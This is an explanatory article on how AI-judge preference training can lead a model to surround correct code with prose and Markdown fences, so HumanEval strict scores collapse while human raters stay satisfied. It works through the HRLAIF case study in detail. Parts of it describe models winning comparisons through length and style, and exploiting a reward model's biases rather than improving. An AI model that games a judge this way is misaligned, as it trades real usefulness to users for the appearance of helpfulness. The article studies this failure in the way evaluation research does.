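# Why AI feedback can make a model's code answers look more helpful but stop running

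## AI feedback and executable code

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) trains a language model on the preferences of another AI model, the AI judge, instead of people's preferences. Developers mostly use it to make chat assistants more helpful. Those assistants also write a lot of code. Unlike most other text, code may go to a program before a person reads it, and an answer that suits a human reader can be useless to the program.

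Suppose a user asks for a Python function that adds two numbers and wants only the code, with no explanation. One model returns two lines:

```
def add(a, b):
    return a + b
```

Another model returns the same two lines with a sentence on either side:

```
Here is a function that adds two numbers:

def add(a, b):
    return a + b

It takes two arguments and returns their sum.
```

Many people would prefer a longer answer that explains the code. A beginner can learn from the explanation, and an experienced programmer can use it to check quickly that the model understood the request. *CodeUltraFeedback* (Weyssow, Kamanda et al., 2024), a collection of 10,000 programming requests with AI-judged answers, lists explanation among five qualities of a good code answer because it helps users follow complex code and trust it. People can prefer explanations outside code too. *HRLAIF* (Li, Xiao et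 al., 2024), a study of AI feedback at the Chinese company Tencent, gives the example of finding the total for a $25 haircut with a 15% tip. Human raters accepted the bare answer of $28.75 as satisfactory, but in a direct comparison they preferred an answer that also showed where the $3.75 tip came from.

Python parses the whole file before running any of it, and the opening English sentence causes a syntax error. The function is therefore never defined, and every test that calls it fails, even though the two lines of code that matter are identical in both answers. Chat models also often put rows of backticks around code so that a chat window will display it properly, and these are invalid Python too.

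The better answer depends on who or what receives it. In its *Model Spec* (2024), a public draft on how its models should behave, OpenAI asks whether a bare request for code should get a "chatty" answer with explanation or just code that runs. The user in the example above settled this by adding a format instruction, a requirement on the answer's form rather than its content.

### How a judge's preferences get into a model

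Training starts from a base model, which has learned from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. Given a question, it will often continue in the same vein instead of answering. Supervised fine-tuning turns it into an assistant by training it to reproduce, piece by piece, good answers to prompts, written by people or by a stronger model. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) describes this stage as teaching formatting and basic instruction-following, while later preference training works largely on style.

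Preference training needs comparisons, so the developers next sample several answers to each prompt. Li and colleagues used 18,500 prompts and collected nine answers to each, which gives 36 possible pairs per prompt. One answer came from the fine-tuned model, four from closely related models, and four from other models such as ChatGPT and GPT-4.

The AI judge then labels the pairs. Li and colleagues gave gpt-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model, the question and two answers, and asked it to write an evaluation and then rate the "helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, level of details" of each answer on a scale from 1 to 10. Because the order of the answers can sway a judge, they ran every comparison in both orders and averaged the scores. The criteria do not mention format instructions, and the judge reads the code without running it.

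Other teams have set up the judge differently. In the Google study *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) asked the judge which of two answers was better and recorded the probabilities it gave to "1" and "2", so that a label could show a slight preference, say 60 to 40, as well as a strong one. Weyssow and colleagues had their judge grade the answers to each request on only one quality, such as explanation for 2,000 requests and how well the answers followed instructions for another 2,000.

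The usual next step is to train a reward model, a second language model altered to output a single score for any prompt and answer. Training pushes the preferred answer's score above the rejected one's, and the gap between them represents the odds that the judge would pick one over the other. Li and colleagues' reward model agreed with the judge on 85% of the pairs held back from training. But the labels don't include the judge's reasons. If the judge tends to favour code with explanation around it, explanation, like correctness, will predict a high score. It may even be easier to learn than correctness, since explanation is easy to see and bugs often aren't.

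The last stage is reinforcement learning, commonly with an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO). The model in training writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and PPO adjusts the model in small, limited steps so that answers with better-than-expected scores become more likely. This cycle repeats many times. Without a constraint, it would reinforce anything that raises the score, including answers that exploit the reward model's mistakes. Developers therefore subtract a KL penalty from the score, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The penalty grows as the model drifts from the fine-tuned model it started as, and its weight is written β.

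Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only on answers similar to those it learned from, and without the penalty, the trained model may end up giving only a few high-scoring answers. The penalty applies to any drift from the original model, wanted or unwanted, and includes no rule about format.

The same paper introduced direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs neither the reward model nor PPO. For each labelled pair, DPO trains the model to make the preferred answer more likely and the rejected answer less likely, relative to the starting model. The updates are largest for pairs that the model currently orders wrongly. Rafailov and colleagues proved that DPO has the same objective as maximising reward under a KL penalty, and β still controls how far the model may move. If the explained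 version of the adding function is marked as the winner, DPO trains the model towards opening with "Here is a function" and away from opening with `def`.

Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) used a DPO pipeline of this kind in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*. They fine-tuned each base model on a teacher model's answers to a tenth of the prompts, had an AI judge label pairs of answers to the rest, and then ran DPO. Their results give reason to doubt how much the AI feedback contributes. The gains came almost entirely from combining a weak teacher (GPT-3.5) with a stronger judge (GPT-4), and plain fine-tuning on GPT-4's own answers matched or beat the full pipeline. For code, this suggests that unwanted explanation can also come from the teacher. If the teacher wraps its code in prose, the model can learn to do the same during fine-tuning, before the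 judge compares any answers.

Neither the PPO version nor the DPO version runs the code at any stage. Developers can add a separate kind of training that does, with a reward based on a test suite. Lambert describes such training, called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, as the newest part of the standard recipe.

### Why developers use AI labels

The most obvious reason to use AI feedback is that it costs far less than human feedback. Li and colleagues paid about ¥0.32 to have gpt-3.5-turbo label all the pairs for one prompt. They estimated that human labels would cost about ¥150, which seems low, since 36 pairs at their three-annotator rate of ¥6.3 per pair would cost ¥227. Even at ¥150 per prompt, human labels for 18,500 prompts would cost about ¥2.8 million, compared with about ¥6,000 for AI labels. Lambert puts 2026 prices at a dollar or more for a single human preference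 label, sometimes above ten dollars, and less than a cent for an AI label. AI labelling is also fast, and a developer who changes the labelling instructions can relabel the whole dataset without recruiting anyone.

The idea came from the narrower problem of training an assistant to handle harmful requests without collecting human labels for harm. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic coined the term RLAIF and had a language model compare pairs of answers against short written principles. They said this was partly to save the time that new human labels take. They kept human labels for helpfulness, so in the original RLAIF no AI judged which of two answers was more helpful, a comparison that answers with explained code tend to win.

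Lee and colleagues compared AI and human labels in a paper that first appeared in 2023. They trained one model on each kind of label and had people compare each model's answers with those of a baseline that had only had supervised fine-tuning. On summaries, people preferred the model trained on AI labels over the baseline 71% of the time and the model trained on human labels 73% of the time. For helpful dialogue, the figures were 63% and 64%. Neither difference was statistically significant, and Lee and colleagues estimated that the AI labels cost less than a tenth as much. Both kinds of training made answers longer, but both models still beat the baseline after a correction for length. The third task was harmless dialogue. None of the tasks involved programming, so the results don't show whether AI labels work as well for code.

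Lambert writes that RLAIF "has become a default method", although he adds that human labels are still used. As a rule of thumb, he says human labels are noisy but have little bias, whereas AI labels are "low-noise and high-bias". Human raters will disagree about whether an explanation improves a code answer, and some of their disagreement cancels out. A single AI judge that slightly favors explanations can apply that bias to every pair in the dataset.

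### Three ways for a code answer to fail

Judged helpfulness is a win rate or score, such as the 71% above, that people or an AI judge give the trained model's answers after reading them without running the code. An execution test runs the program and compares its output with the correct output. The two measures can move in opposite directions because readers can ignore a sentence of prose in the code that would stop it from running.

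Researchers call it a regression when further training makes a model worse at something it could do before. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes several regressions found while building InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that set the standard pattern of fine-tuning, reward model and PPO. About 40 human contractors provided the labels. After the training, GPT-3 did worse on some public tests of reading comprehension and translation, which the paper calls an "alignment tax".

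In their study, however, the trained models met explicit constraints, such as a limit of two paragraphs, more often than GPT-3 did. The contractors recorded this separately from overall quality. So preference training doesn't have to make models worse at following format instructions. Much depends on what the human or model labellers reward.

A fall on an execution test can look like lost programming skill when the skill is intact. The adding function, with its instruction to return only the code and no explanation, is enough to show three different failures:

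| Failure | Example | Runs as written? | Correct code? | Obeys the instruction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong code | A bare function that returns `a - b` | Yes | No | Yes |
| Correct code in an unrunnable answer | The right function between two sentences | No | Yes | No |
| Runnable answer that breaks another instruction | The right function with the explanation in a comment | Yes | Yes | No |

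In the wrong code, the function runs but has a programming error, so it returns −1 for 2 and 3. In the unrunnable answer, the function is correct but the text around it stops the program from running. A person could copy out the middle two lines and have a working function. Python ignores any text after a hash sign, so the explanation that broke the program as a plain sentence doesn't affect it as a comment. The answer with the comment therefore passes the tests, even though it includes something the user had asked the model to leave out.

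A strict score comes from running the answer exactly as the model wrote it, so both wrong code and unrunnable answers fail. An extracted score comes from running only the code, after software has removed everything else. Correct code surrounded by prose then passes, while wrong code still fails. Correct code with a comment passes under both scores. An answer can also have both problems, and removing the prose around a function that wrongly subtracts does not correct the function.

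The text around a model's code matters more as the code itself improves. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications*, a 2025 survey, reports that success rates on HumanEval, a standard set of short Python problems, have risen from single digits to over 95%. If a model could solve such problems before preference training but fails nearly all of them afterward, the text around its code is the first thing to check.

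## How execution tests score an answer

HumanEval, the best-known execution test for code models, is older than ChatGPT. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) introduced it in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, the paper on OpenAI's early code model Codex. They wrote all 164 problems by hand, because Codex had learned from GitHub, where solutions to many published problems were already available. Each problem has a function signature (the `def` line), a docstring that describes in words what the function should do, a reference solution, and an average of 7.7 unit tests. The prompt contains only the signature, the docstring and sometimes a few lines of setup. In this form, the adding function would look like this:

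```
def add(a, b):
    """Return the sum of a and b."""
```

The model has to continue the text, and a correct continuation is a single indented line, `return a + b`. The harness is the software that prompts the model, prepares its answer and runs the tests. It joins the model's line to the prompt, adds tests such as `assert add(2, 3) == 5`, and runs the whole file in a sandbox, an isolated environment where a faulty or malicious program can do little damage. The answer passes only if it passes every test.

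Chen and colleagues ran Codex's answers instead of comparing their text with reference solutions, because two correct programs can look very different. When they measured textual overlap with the reference solutions, correct and incorrect answers often had similar scores. With one attempt per problem, the largest Codex model solved 28.8%, while GPT-3, which had no special training on code, solved none.

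A model that continues text may write past the end of the function, adding a second function or code that calls the first. The harness therefore cuts the output at a stop sequence, in this case a new line that begins with `class`, `def`, `if`, `print` or a hash sign. The body of a Python function is indented, so any of these at the left margin means the function is over.

### Pass@k

The usual HumanEval score is pass@1, the share of problems solved by a single sampled answer. Chen and colleagues also wanted to know how often at least one of several answers would pass. They sampled n answers to each problem (200 in their experiments), counted the number c that passed, and calculated the chance that a random selection of k answers would include at least one of those:

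pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers out of n, and C(n−c, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers that all fail. The benchmark score is the average over all problems. If 3 of 10 answers to a problem pass, then:

- For k = 1, pass@1 = 1 − 7/10 = 0.30.
- For k = 5, pass@5 = 1 − 21/252 ≈ 0.92.

A simpler formula, 1 − (1 − c/n)^k, gives only 0.83 for k = 5. It applies when each answer goes back into the pool after being drawn, so the same failed answer can come up twice. Chen and colleagues show that this estimate is biased.

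Extra attempts raise the score only if the model sometimes gives a runnable answer. If it surrounds every function with prose and the harness doesn't remove that prose, pass@k is zero for every k. If its code is always right and it leaves out the prose one time in ten, pass@1 is 0.10 but pass@10 is about 0.65. A model that returns only code but gets it right one time in ten would have the same scores, so pass@k alone can't distinguish a formatting habit from weak programming.

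### Turning a chat answer into a program

A chat model usually replies to the prompt instead of continuing it. It writes out the whole function again, often between rows of backticks (a Markdown fence), and may add an explanation. Stop sequences can then cut off the code. If the reply opens with "Here is a function that adds two numbers:" and the function starts on a later line, the harness cuts the answer at `def`, leaving only the English sentence. Later cleaning can't recover the code.

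Harnesses for chat models therefore need other ways to find the program in an answer. EvalPlus, a widely used open-source harness, accepts either a function body to join to the prompt or a complete function that runs without it. According to its documentation, a model's output may not compile because it includes lines of natural language or unfinished extra code. EvalPlus provides one tool to clean answers and another to check whether they are valid code before and after cleaning. Since version 0.3.1, released in October 2024, users have been able to generate answers, clean them and run the tests with a single command, so they can get an extracted score without seeing the strict one.

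The simplest way to extract code is to take the text inside the fence. The harness in *A Strong MoE Is All You Need for Process Supervision* (2026) does this and also deletes the prompt if the model has repeated it. *Learning to Stop without Learning to Stop* (2026) uses the last fenced block or, if there is no usable block, the code that follows the model's reasoning. If an answer gives the function in one block and example calls in a second, taking the last block discards the function.

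Parser-based extraction can work without a code fence. The harness looks for a stretch of lines that is valid Python and keeps its import statements, definitions and variable assignments. If the harness is given the name of the function the tests will call, it can also drop any definitions that function doesn't use.

Suppose a model gives four answers to the adding problem, all with the same correct line, `return a + b`. The first is the bare function body, and the other three contain the complete function. A harness could score them by any of these rules:

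- **Strict:** join the answer to the prompt exactly as the model wrote it.
- **Fence:** run what is inside the fence, or the answer as written if there is no fence.
- **Parser:** run the longest stretch of valid Python that defines `add`, joining the answer to the prompt first if it has no complete function.

| Answer | Strict | Fence | Parser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare function body | Pass | Pass | Pass |
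| Fenced code | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Fenced code with prose around it | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Unfenced code with prose around it | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Score | 25% | 75% | 100% |

The way a test extracts code from an answer can greatly affect the score. In *Exploring the Impact of the Output Format*, Macedo, Tian and colleagues (2024) asked 11 models to translate programs between programming languages. Depending on the model, between 26.4% and 73.7% of the answers needed cleaning before they could run. The answers came in six forms, only one of which was plain code. Average measured accuracy was up to six times as high with the best combination of prompt and extraction as when the answers went straight to the compiler.

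Extraction can also change which model looks better. Kowalczuk, Weißl and colleagues (2026) tested eight older open models on code translation in *CodeTransBenchmark* and scored the same answers under four extraction rules. When they removed only the fence markers, the general-purpose model Dolphin-Mixtral scored 24.4% and Codestral, a model specialised in code, scored 23.7%. Their most flexible rule gives each line points for features of code, such as brackets and keywords, and subtracts points for features of prose, such as bullet points and introductory phrases. Under that rule Dolphin-Mixtral scored 27.5% and Codestral 56.3%. More than half of Codestral's successful translations contained natural language, so removing only the fence markers made the best model in the study look slightly worse than the runner-up.

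Another of the four rules treated every answer as the continuation of a code fence opened at the end of the prompt. Llama 3 and Phi-3 scored 17.9% and 9.8% under the flexible rule but zero under this one, because they often began with a remark about the code instead. A score of zero can therefore come from a harness built for the wrong format.

A harness can make the same mistake with an answer that follows the format instruction. In *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation*, Jadhav, La Placa and colleagues (2026) had models put their code inside JSON, a data format in which a line break within a string is written as `\n`. The models sometimes added a second backslash, and pass rates dropped to near zero unless the harness corrected for this.

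### Separating format from correctness

An answer that can't run can't pass, so the strict score is always the product of two numbers:

strict score = share of answers in runnable form × pass rate among those answers

Consider a model that solves 70% of problems before preference training and always returns bare code. After training, its strict score is 3.5%. Here are two ways this could have happened:

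| Model | Share in runnable form | Pass rate among those | Strict score | Extracted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 100% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| After training, with prose added | 5% | 70% | 3.5% | 70% |
| After training, with skill lost | 100% | 3.5% | 3.5% | 3.5% |

The strict score is the same for both trained models, so it can't show which of the two things happened. The extracted score can, but it stays at 70% when the model starts adding prose, so a developer who tracked only that score would miss a change that breaks any program expecting bare code. A developer needs both scores, computed from the same answers.

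The table assumes that the code in runnable answers is correct as often as the code in the others. That may be false, for example if the model tends to add more explanation on hard problems. The few answers containing only code would then be mostly for easy problems, and their pass rate would overstate the model's skill. The extracted score avoids this problem if the extraction works, because it covers every answer.

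A syntax error can also come from a lack of skill rather than from formatting. In Kowalczuk and colleagues' study, 69% of the translations by Mistral, one of the weaker models, still failed to compile after flexible extraction, compared with 14% of Codestral's. They attribute most such failures to a poor grasp of the target language. The decomposition separates format from skill only if "runnable form" means that nothing around the code stops it from running, so a missing bracket inside the function counts as wrong code.

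In *Corrective Diffusion Language Models* (2025), the fine-tuned models learned to write Markdown fences from their training examples, while the original model never produced one. Scoring the raw output counted each fence as a syntax error, so the paper also gives scores with the fences removed. No AI judge was involved, so fine-tuning alone was enough to change the format.

Differences between test harnesses can also look like differences between models. In *Accelerated Sampling from Masked Diffusion Models via Entropy Bounded Unmasking* (2025), the raw HumanEval output of the model Dream 7B scored around 8% below the result its developers reported. Extracting the function from the output reduced the gap to under 2%.

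### Strict and lenient scores in mathematics

The same split appears outside programming. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on mathematics problems, rewarding it only if its final number was correct and inside an answer tag or a box. They then scored its answers with both a strict rule, which was the same as the reward, and a lenient rule, which used the last number in the answer if there was no tag or box.

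A version trained on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, gained 0.13 in strict accuracy on MATH-500, a set of harder competition problems. Its lenient accuracy rose by only 0.03, so most of the apparent improvement came from putting answers where the grader checks for them. Another version, trained on both kinds of problem, gained 0.12 in strict accuracy and lost 0.01 in lenient accuracy.

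One of their examples is a GSM8K problem about DVDs. Before training, the model got the correct answer, 7, but failed strict scoring because it left off the tag. After training, it did essentially the same arithmetic and added the tag. This is the reverse of the failure in code, where training may teach the model to add text the grader can't handle. In both cases, the strict score changes a lot while the quality of the underlying answers hardly changes.

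Du and colleagues also checked whether the strict score was close to the lenient score multiplied by the share of answers with a valid wrapper. The difference was never more than 0.025 across six conditions, but for the untrained model that was half of the strict score of 0.050. That model wrapped about 9% of its answers. Just over half of the wrapped answers were correct, compared with 27.5% of all its answers. Judging by the reported confidence intervals, there were about 120 test problems, so the comparison rests on roughly 11 wrapped answers. Still, it shows why the pass rate among well-formatted answers can't simply be used as the overall pass rate.

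Longer training brought some real improvement. After 2,000 more steps, lenient accuracy rose from 0.300 to 0.408. Strict accuracy rose from 0.050 to the same 0.408, because by then the model was wrapping 98% of its answers. Once nearly every answer is in the right form, any further gain in the strict score has to come from better answers.

Pass@k is another way to test what a model could already do before training. Du and colleagues picked out 29 GSM8K problems that a related model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. When they sampled the original model 64 times on each problem, it solved all 29 at least once. This suggests that training made existing solutions more likely, although some of the successes could be lucky, since the model had 64 attempts at each numerical answer. Luck is less of a concern in code, where a program has to pass several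 tests.

### Tests of format instructions

A strict score shows whether an answer runs, but not always whether the model followed instructions. The original HumanEval prompt doesn't tell the model to return only code, so a chat model given just a signature and a docstring could reasonably explain its answer and fail the test without disobeying. An answer can also pass despite an unwanted explanation, as in the earlier example where the explanation was in a comment.

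Some benchmarks directly test whether a model follows instructions. IFEval, which Google researchers released in 2023, has about 500 prompts with instructions that a simple program can check, such as a minimum number of words or a ban on commas. A model's score can be the share of individual instructions it follows or the share of prompts where it follows all of them. IFBench, a 2025 benchmark from the Allen Institute for AI, adds 58 new kinds of constraint because models had become good at the kinds in existing tests but did less well on unfamiliar ones.

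IFEval also has strict and loose versions. The loose version checks the answer again after removing the first line, the last line or the asterisks that Markdown uses for emphasis, and accepts it if any of these variants complies. This is meant to forgive introductions such as "Sure, here it is", which seems fair for an essay, but the same line in a code file would stop the code from running. *A Strong MoE Is All You Need for Process Supervision* reports loose scores as its main results, but its training procedure counts an answer as correct only if it passes the strict version. A reader interested in runnable output would want the strict scores as well.

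Neither benchmark runs code to see whether it is correct. Jadhav and colleagues combined the two concerns by testing five OpenAI models on HumanEval+, a version of HumanEval with many more tests. They varied the required format (free-form, JSON or XML), the role given to the model, and the urgency of the request, giving 27 combinations. The harness recorded how it extracted the code from each answer, to distinguish formatting failures from faulty solutions.

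In GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, combining all three kinds of demand lowered pass@1 by 3 to 12 percentage points more than the separate effects would predict. The newer GPT-4.1 models were less affected, and o3-mini, a reasoning model, did better when it had to use a structured format. The scores are for code extracted from the answers, so format demands may have affected the code itself as well as its packaging. The limit of 512 tokens (pieces of text) for every model except o3-mini may also have lowered scores by cutting off some of the longer answers.

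A formatting benchmark doesn't necessarily check syntax. Wang, Zhou and Ding (2026) built *FMBench* to test whether models can reorganise documents into a specified Markdown layout, and they list broken code fences among the errors they care about. But the benchmark's structure score measures how similar a summary of the model's output is to a summary of a reference document. A missing fence could stop a program from running but barely change that score. If the instruction is to return only code, a better check would be to parse the answer as written and then look for comments.

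### HumanEval in 2026

A function can pass HumanEval's tests and still be wrong, because an average of 7.7 tests per problem can miss many bugs. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia et al., 2023) introduced HumanEval+, which has about 80 times as many tests and catches wrong code that passes the original ones. In an example from the EvalPlus documentation, GPT-4 scores 88.4% on the original tests and 76.8% with the extra tests added. The extra tests measure correctness more accurately, but they don't help detect prose around the code.

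Strong models now score so high that neither version reliably separates them. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls a benchmark saturated when the best models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest that seems achievable. It gives HumanEval as a well-known example and finds saturation in 29 of the 60 benchmarks it analyses.

Recent models score close together on HumanEval+. In *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), which gave each model five attempts at each problem, Claude Opus 5 scored 95.2%, GPT-6 Astra 94.8% and the older Claude Sonnet 4.6 92.6%. The gap between the highest and lowest scores is equivalent to between four and five of the 164 problems. All three 95% confidence intervals overlap, and the interval for Opus 5 runs from 92.0% to 98.2%. On the paper's own benchmark, which tests agents on business tasks, Opus 5 scored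 66.5%, Sonnet 4.6 59.2% and GPT-6 Astra 58.3%, which left more room to tell the models apart.

Saturation matters less for detecting a format regression. If a model's code is right about 95% of the time, its strict score is roughly 0.95 times the share of its answers in runnable form. A strict score of 48% would mean that something around the code stopped about half the answers from running. A harness that extracts the code first would still give a score of about 95%.

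## The experiment in which code stopped running

In March 2024, Li and colleagues gave the first clear account of AI feedback making a model's code unrunnable. Their main goal was a method that improved both preference and satisfaction, because after RLAIF people preferred their model's answers in direct comparisons but found fewer of them satisfactory. A one-paragraph appendix reports that the trained model solved almost none of the HumanEval problems, although people were as satisfied with its code as before.

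### Two training runs from one model

Li and colleagues built the starting model from Llama 2 13B, an open model that Meta released in 2023. They trained it further on 100 billion tokens of Chinese and English text and then fine-tuned it on cleaned-up GPT answers. They then ran two kinds of AI feedback on it with the same settings. The basic run used the judge's labels unchanged for every prompt. The hybrid run, which gives the paper its title, used a different labelling method for mathematics and multiple-choice questions. It also added 1,000 harmful prompts to the 18,500 that both runs shared.

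Both runs used a reward model and PPO with a KL penalty, but the paper doesn't give the penalty's weight. The penalty didn't prevent the basic run's benchmark scores from dropping, and it's impossible to say whether a heavier one would have. PPO ran on 16 GPUs with one prompt on each, so 360 steps would cover about 5,800 prompts, less than a third of the collection. The basic run's scores had already dropped by then.

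The team tested both runs every 120 steps on four benchmarks: C-Eval and MMLU (multiple-choice exams in Chinese and English, respectively), GSM8K, and HumanEval. The prompts included five solved examples for the exams, eight for GSM8K, and none for HumanEval. A model that has picked up a habit of explaining can still copy the format of solved examples. On HumanEval it had only the instruction to go by, so that benchmark was the most exposed to a change in format.

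### The judge's instructions

The four criteria for gpt-3.5-turbo were helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and "level of details", and none mentioned the prompt's format. A judge could still consider an unwanted explanation unhelpful or irrelevant, but the last criterion favors including it. If two answers contain the same function and one also explains it, they are equally accurate, but the one with the explanation has more detail.

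These criteria come from *Vicuna*, a March 2023 blog post in which LMSYS, a group of university researchers, presented a new chatbot. They had GPT-4 write 80 questions and rate several chatbots' answers for helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and detail. LMSYS called this a "fun and non-scientific evaluation" and noticed that GPT-4 was "not very good at judging coding/math tasks". A year later, researchers at Tencent used almost the same wording to produce training labels, with a weaker model than GPT-4 as the judge.

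In between, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators*, had ChatGPT compare Vicuna's answers with its own and found that swapping the order of the answers changed the verdict on 66 of the 80 questions. They rewrote the template so that the judge explains its evaluation before giving scores, and they averaged the scores over both orders. Li and colleagues adopted both changes.

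The repaired judge was still not very accurate. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, ChatGPT's verdicts (win, tie or loss) matched the majority of three human annotators 58.7% of the time, even with three sampled evaluations for each order of the answers. The annotators matched the majority 71.7% of the time on average, though this figure is slightly inflated because each annotator's own vote counted towards the majority.

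Li and colleagues compared the judge's labels with those of human evaluators on 500 pairs from each main category, excluding ties so that guessing would be right half the time. The judge agreed with people on 78.05% of pairs for open questions, 56.60% for a category combining reasoning, reading comprehension and summaries, 55.55% for mathematics, and 48.13% for multiple choice. They attributed the low figures for mathematics and multiple choice to the judge's weak grasp of correctness and its tendency to score detailed, stylistically appealing answers higher. The check didn't include code, so the judge's accuracy on code is unknown.

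Across all categories, the basic labels agreed with people 58.60% of the time. The reward model agreed with the judge 85% of the time, which suggests that it had learned the judge's mistaken preferences too.

### HumanEval falls to nearly zero

The paper prints one HumanEval problem with the model's answers before and after basic RLAIF. The function, `has_close_elements`, checks whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than a given threshold. The prompt contains an import statement, the signature, a docstring with two examples, and an instruction to complete the code "without providing any additional tasks such as testing or explanations".

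The starting model returned only the indented body of the function. Two nested loops compare each pair of numbers and return `True` as soon as a pair is close enough. If no pair is, the function returns `False`. After basic RLAIF, the model wrote the same loops, line for line, inside a much longer answer:

| Part of the answer | Starting model | After basic RLAIF |
|---|---|---|
| Introduction | None | "Here is a possible implementation", followed by the function's name |
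| Code fence | None | Around the code |
| Import, signature and docstring | Not repeated | Repeated in full |
| Nested loops | Correct | The same |
| Explanation after the code | None | Describes the inputs and the result |

The loops are correct. In one of the docstring's examples, the list includes 2.8 and 3.0 and the threshold is 0.3, so the function correctly returns `True`. In the other, the closest numbers are 1.0 apart and the threshold is 0.5, so it correctly returns `False`. The code inside the fence in the trained model's answer is a complete, working function, but the answer as written causes a syntax error.

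The fine-tuned model still followed the instruction, so in this example at least, the prose came from the AI feedback stage.

Li and colleagues interpret the near-zero score as a loss of instruction-following. Their example fits that interpretation, but it is one problem out of 164, and without a score for the code extracted from the answers, it's unclear how many of the other failed answers also contained correct code. "Ability" may also be too strong a word for what the model lost, since it might still have been able to return bare code but stopped doing so by default. Sampling many answers per problem, or testing other format instructions, would have helped to distinguish a lost ability from a changed default.

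The HumanEval result can also explain most of what looks like a general decline. The average over the four benchmarks fell from 47.26 before training to 39.42 after 360 steps of basic RLAIF, a total loss of about 31 points across the four scores. The basic run's best checkpoint (a saved version of the model) scored 30.48% on HumanEval, or 50 of the 164 problems. If that score fell to zero and the other three stayed the same, the average would be 39.43, almost exactly the reported figure.

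A match that close is partly luck, because the other scores moved too. GSM8K improved somewhat during the basic run, and C-Eval and MMLU were less stable than in the hybrid run. Still, the arithmetic implies that the net change across these three benchmarks, which don't involve code, was small. Li and colleagues attribute the falling average to overfitting, meaning the model had become too closely fitted to an unreliable reward. They may be right, but a developer looking only at the average could easily think the model had become worse at everything.

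A different summary in the same paper could lead a reader to miss the problem entirely, because it lists HumanEval scores of 30.48% for the basic run and 31.70% for the hybrid run, a difference of only two coding problems. These scores come from the checkpoint in each run with the highest average across four benchmarks, a choice that leaves out any checkpoint where the HumanEval score had collapsed.

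### What human readers preferred

An outside team of about 20 people compared the models' answers to 240 prompts in 12 categories, without knowing which model had written which answer. They recorded which of two answers they preferred and whether each was satisfactory, meaning honest, harmless and effectively helpful. Three reviewers voted on each label, and another checked the results. Li and colleagues included the satisfaction label because they had seen models win comparisons by learning a style of answer without improving in knowledge or reasoning.

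| Model | Satisfactory answers (of 240) | Satisfaction rate | Win ratio against starting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 151 | 62.92% | 50% |
| Basic run, early | 150 | 62.50% | 51.45% |
| Basic run, middle | 140 | 58.33% | 58.13% |
| Basic run, late | 131 | 54.58% | 54.37% |
| Hybrid run, middle | 156 | 65.00% | 56.87% |

By the middle of the basic run, people preferred the trained model's answers more often but found 11 fewer of them satisfactory. That is a small number, but the satisfaction rate fell at every checkpoint, which makes the decline more believable. The late checkpoint is 8.3 points below the starting model. (The paper prints 7.92, which is the drop from the early checkpoint.)

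The satisfaction rate for code was 45% both before and after training. The basic model's win ratio on code was 62.5%. If the model had forgotten how to program, readers would probably have marked down more of its code, so this is some evidence that the HumanEval collapse was due to format.

The evidence is thin, though. The 240 prompts work out at 20 per category, so 45% means nine satisfactory answers. The win ratio seems to count a tie as half a win, in which case wins outnumbered losses by five. The most one-sided split that fits is five wins, no losses and 15 ties. Even then, if wins and losses were equally likely, a gap at least that large in either direction would occur about 6% of the time. Over all 240 prompts, wins outnumbered losses by 39, which would be hard to attribute to chance.

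The human ratings and the HumanEval score also come from different prompts. The raters used a Chinese set that covered many kinds of request, while the HumanEval prompts prohibited explanations. The paper doesn't describe the raters running any code. The study shows that after one training run, the model wrote code answers that raters liked at least as much as before, but under a stricter instruction it wrote answers that a harness couldn't run. It doesn't show that people preferred the answers that failed on HumanEval.

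Li and colleagues read individual cases and concluded that the basic model mostly won by making already satisfactory answers longer and more detailed. The added detail also brought more mistakes. For example, one prompt asked for the line that follows a given line in a classical Chinese poem. The basic model gave the right line but then described the poem inaccurately, so the raters found the answer unsatisfactory.

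Extra text may also have hurt results in some of the other categories. Satisfaction fell from 80% to 65% for classification and from 70% to 55% for extracting information, and both tasks often call for a short answer in a set format. The basic model also lost more comparisons than it won for extraction, rewriting and summaries. The paper doesn't break these losses down by cause, and with 20 prompts in each category, a change of 15 points is only three answers.

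### Correctness first in the hybrid run

Li and colleagues thought that unreliable labels were the root of the trouble, so in the hybrid run they gave the judge an easier task. For mathematics and multiple-choice questions, they had reference answers. The judge no longer had to solve the problem itself and could compare an answer's final result with the correct one. The labels then followed three rules:

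- A correct answer beats a wrong one, however well written the wrong one is.
- Two wrong answers tie, and the reward model learns nothing from the pair.
- Between two correct answers, the judge prefers the one with better reasoning.

For multiple choice, the judge identified the option chosen in each answer, and a simple text comparison showed whether it was right. For mathematics, a single instruction covered all three rules. The judge was told to score each answer against the reference from 1 to 10 and take off three points for errors in the working.

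Agreement with human evaluators rose from 55.55% to 80.0% for mathematics and from 48.13% to 82.21% for multiple choice. Labelling a prompt cost only ¥0.03 more. All other helpfulness labels, including any for code, came from the same method as in the basic run.

At step 360, the hybrid run's average was 47.31, just above the starting model's 47.26, while the basic run's had dropped to 39.42. HumanEval scores didn't decline significantly until about step 480. With longer training, the hybrid run's benchmark results also got worse, so the new labels only delayed the decline.

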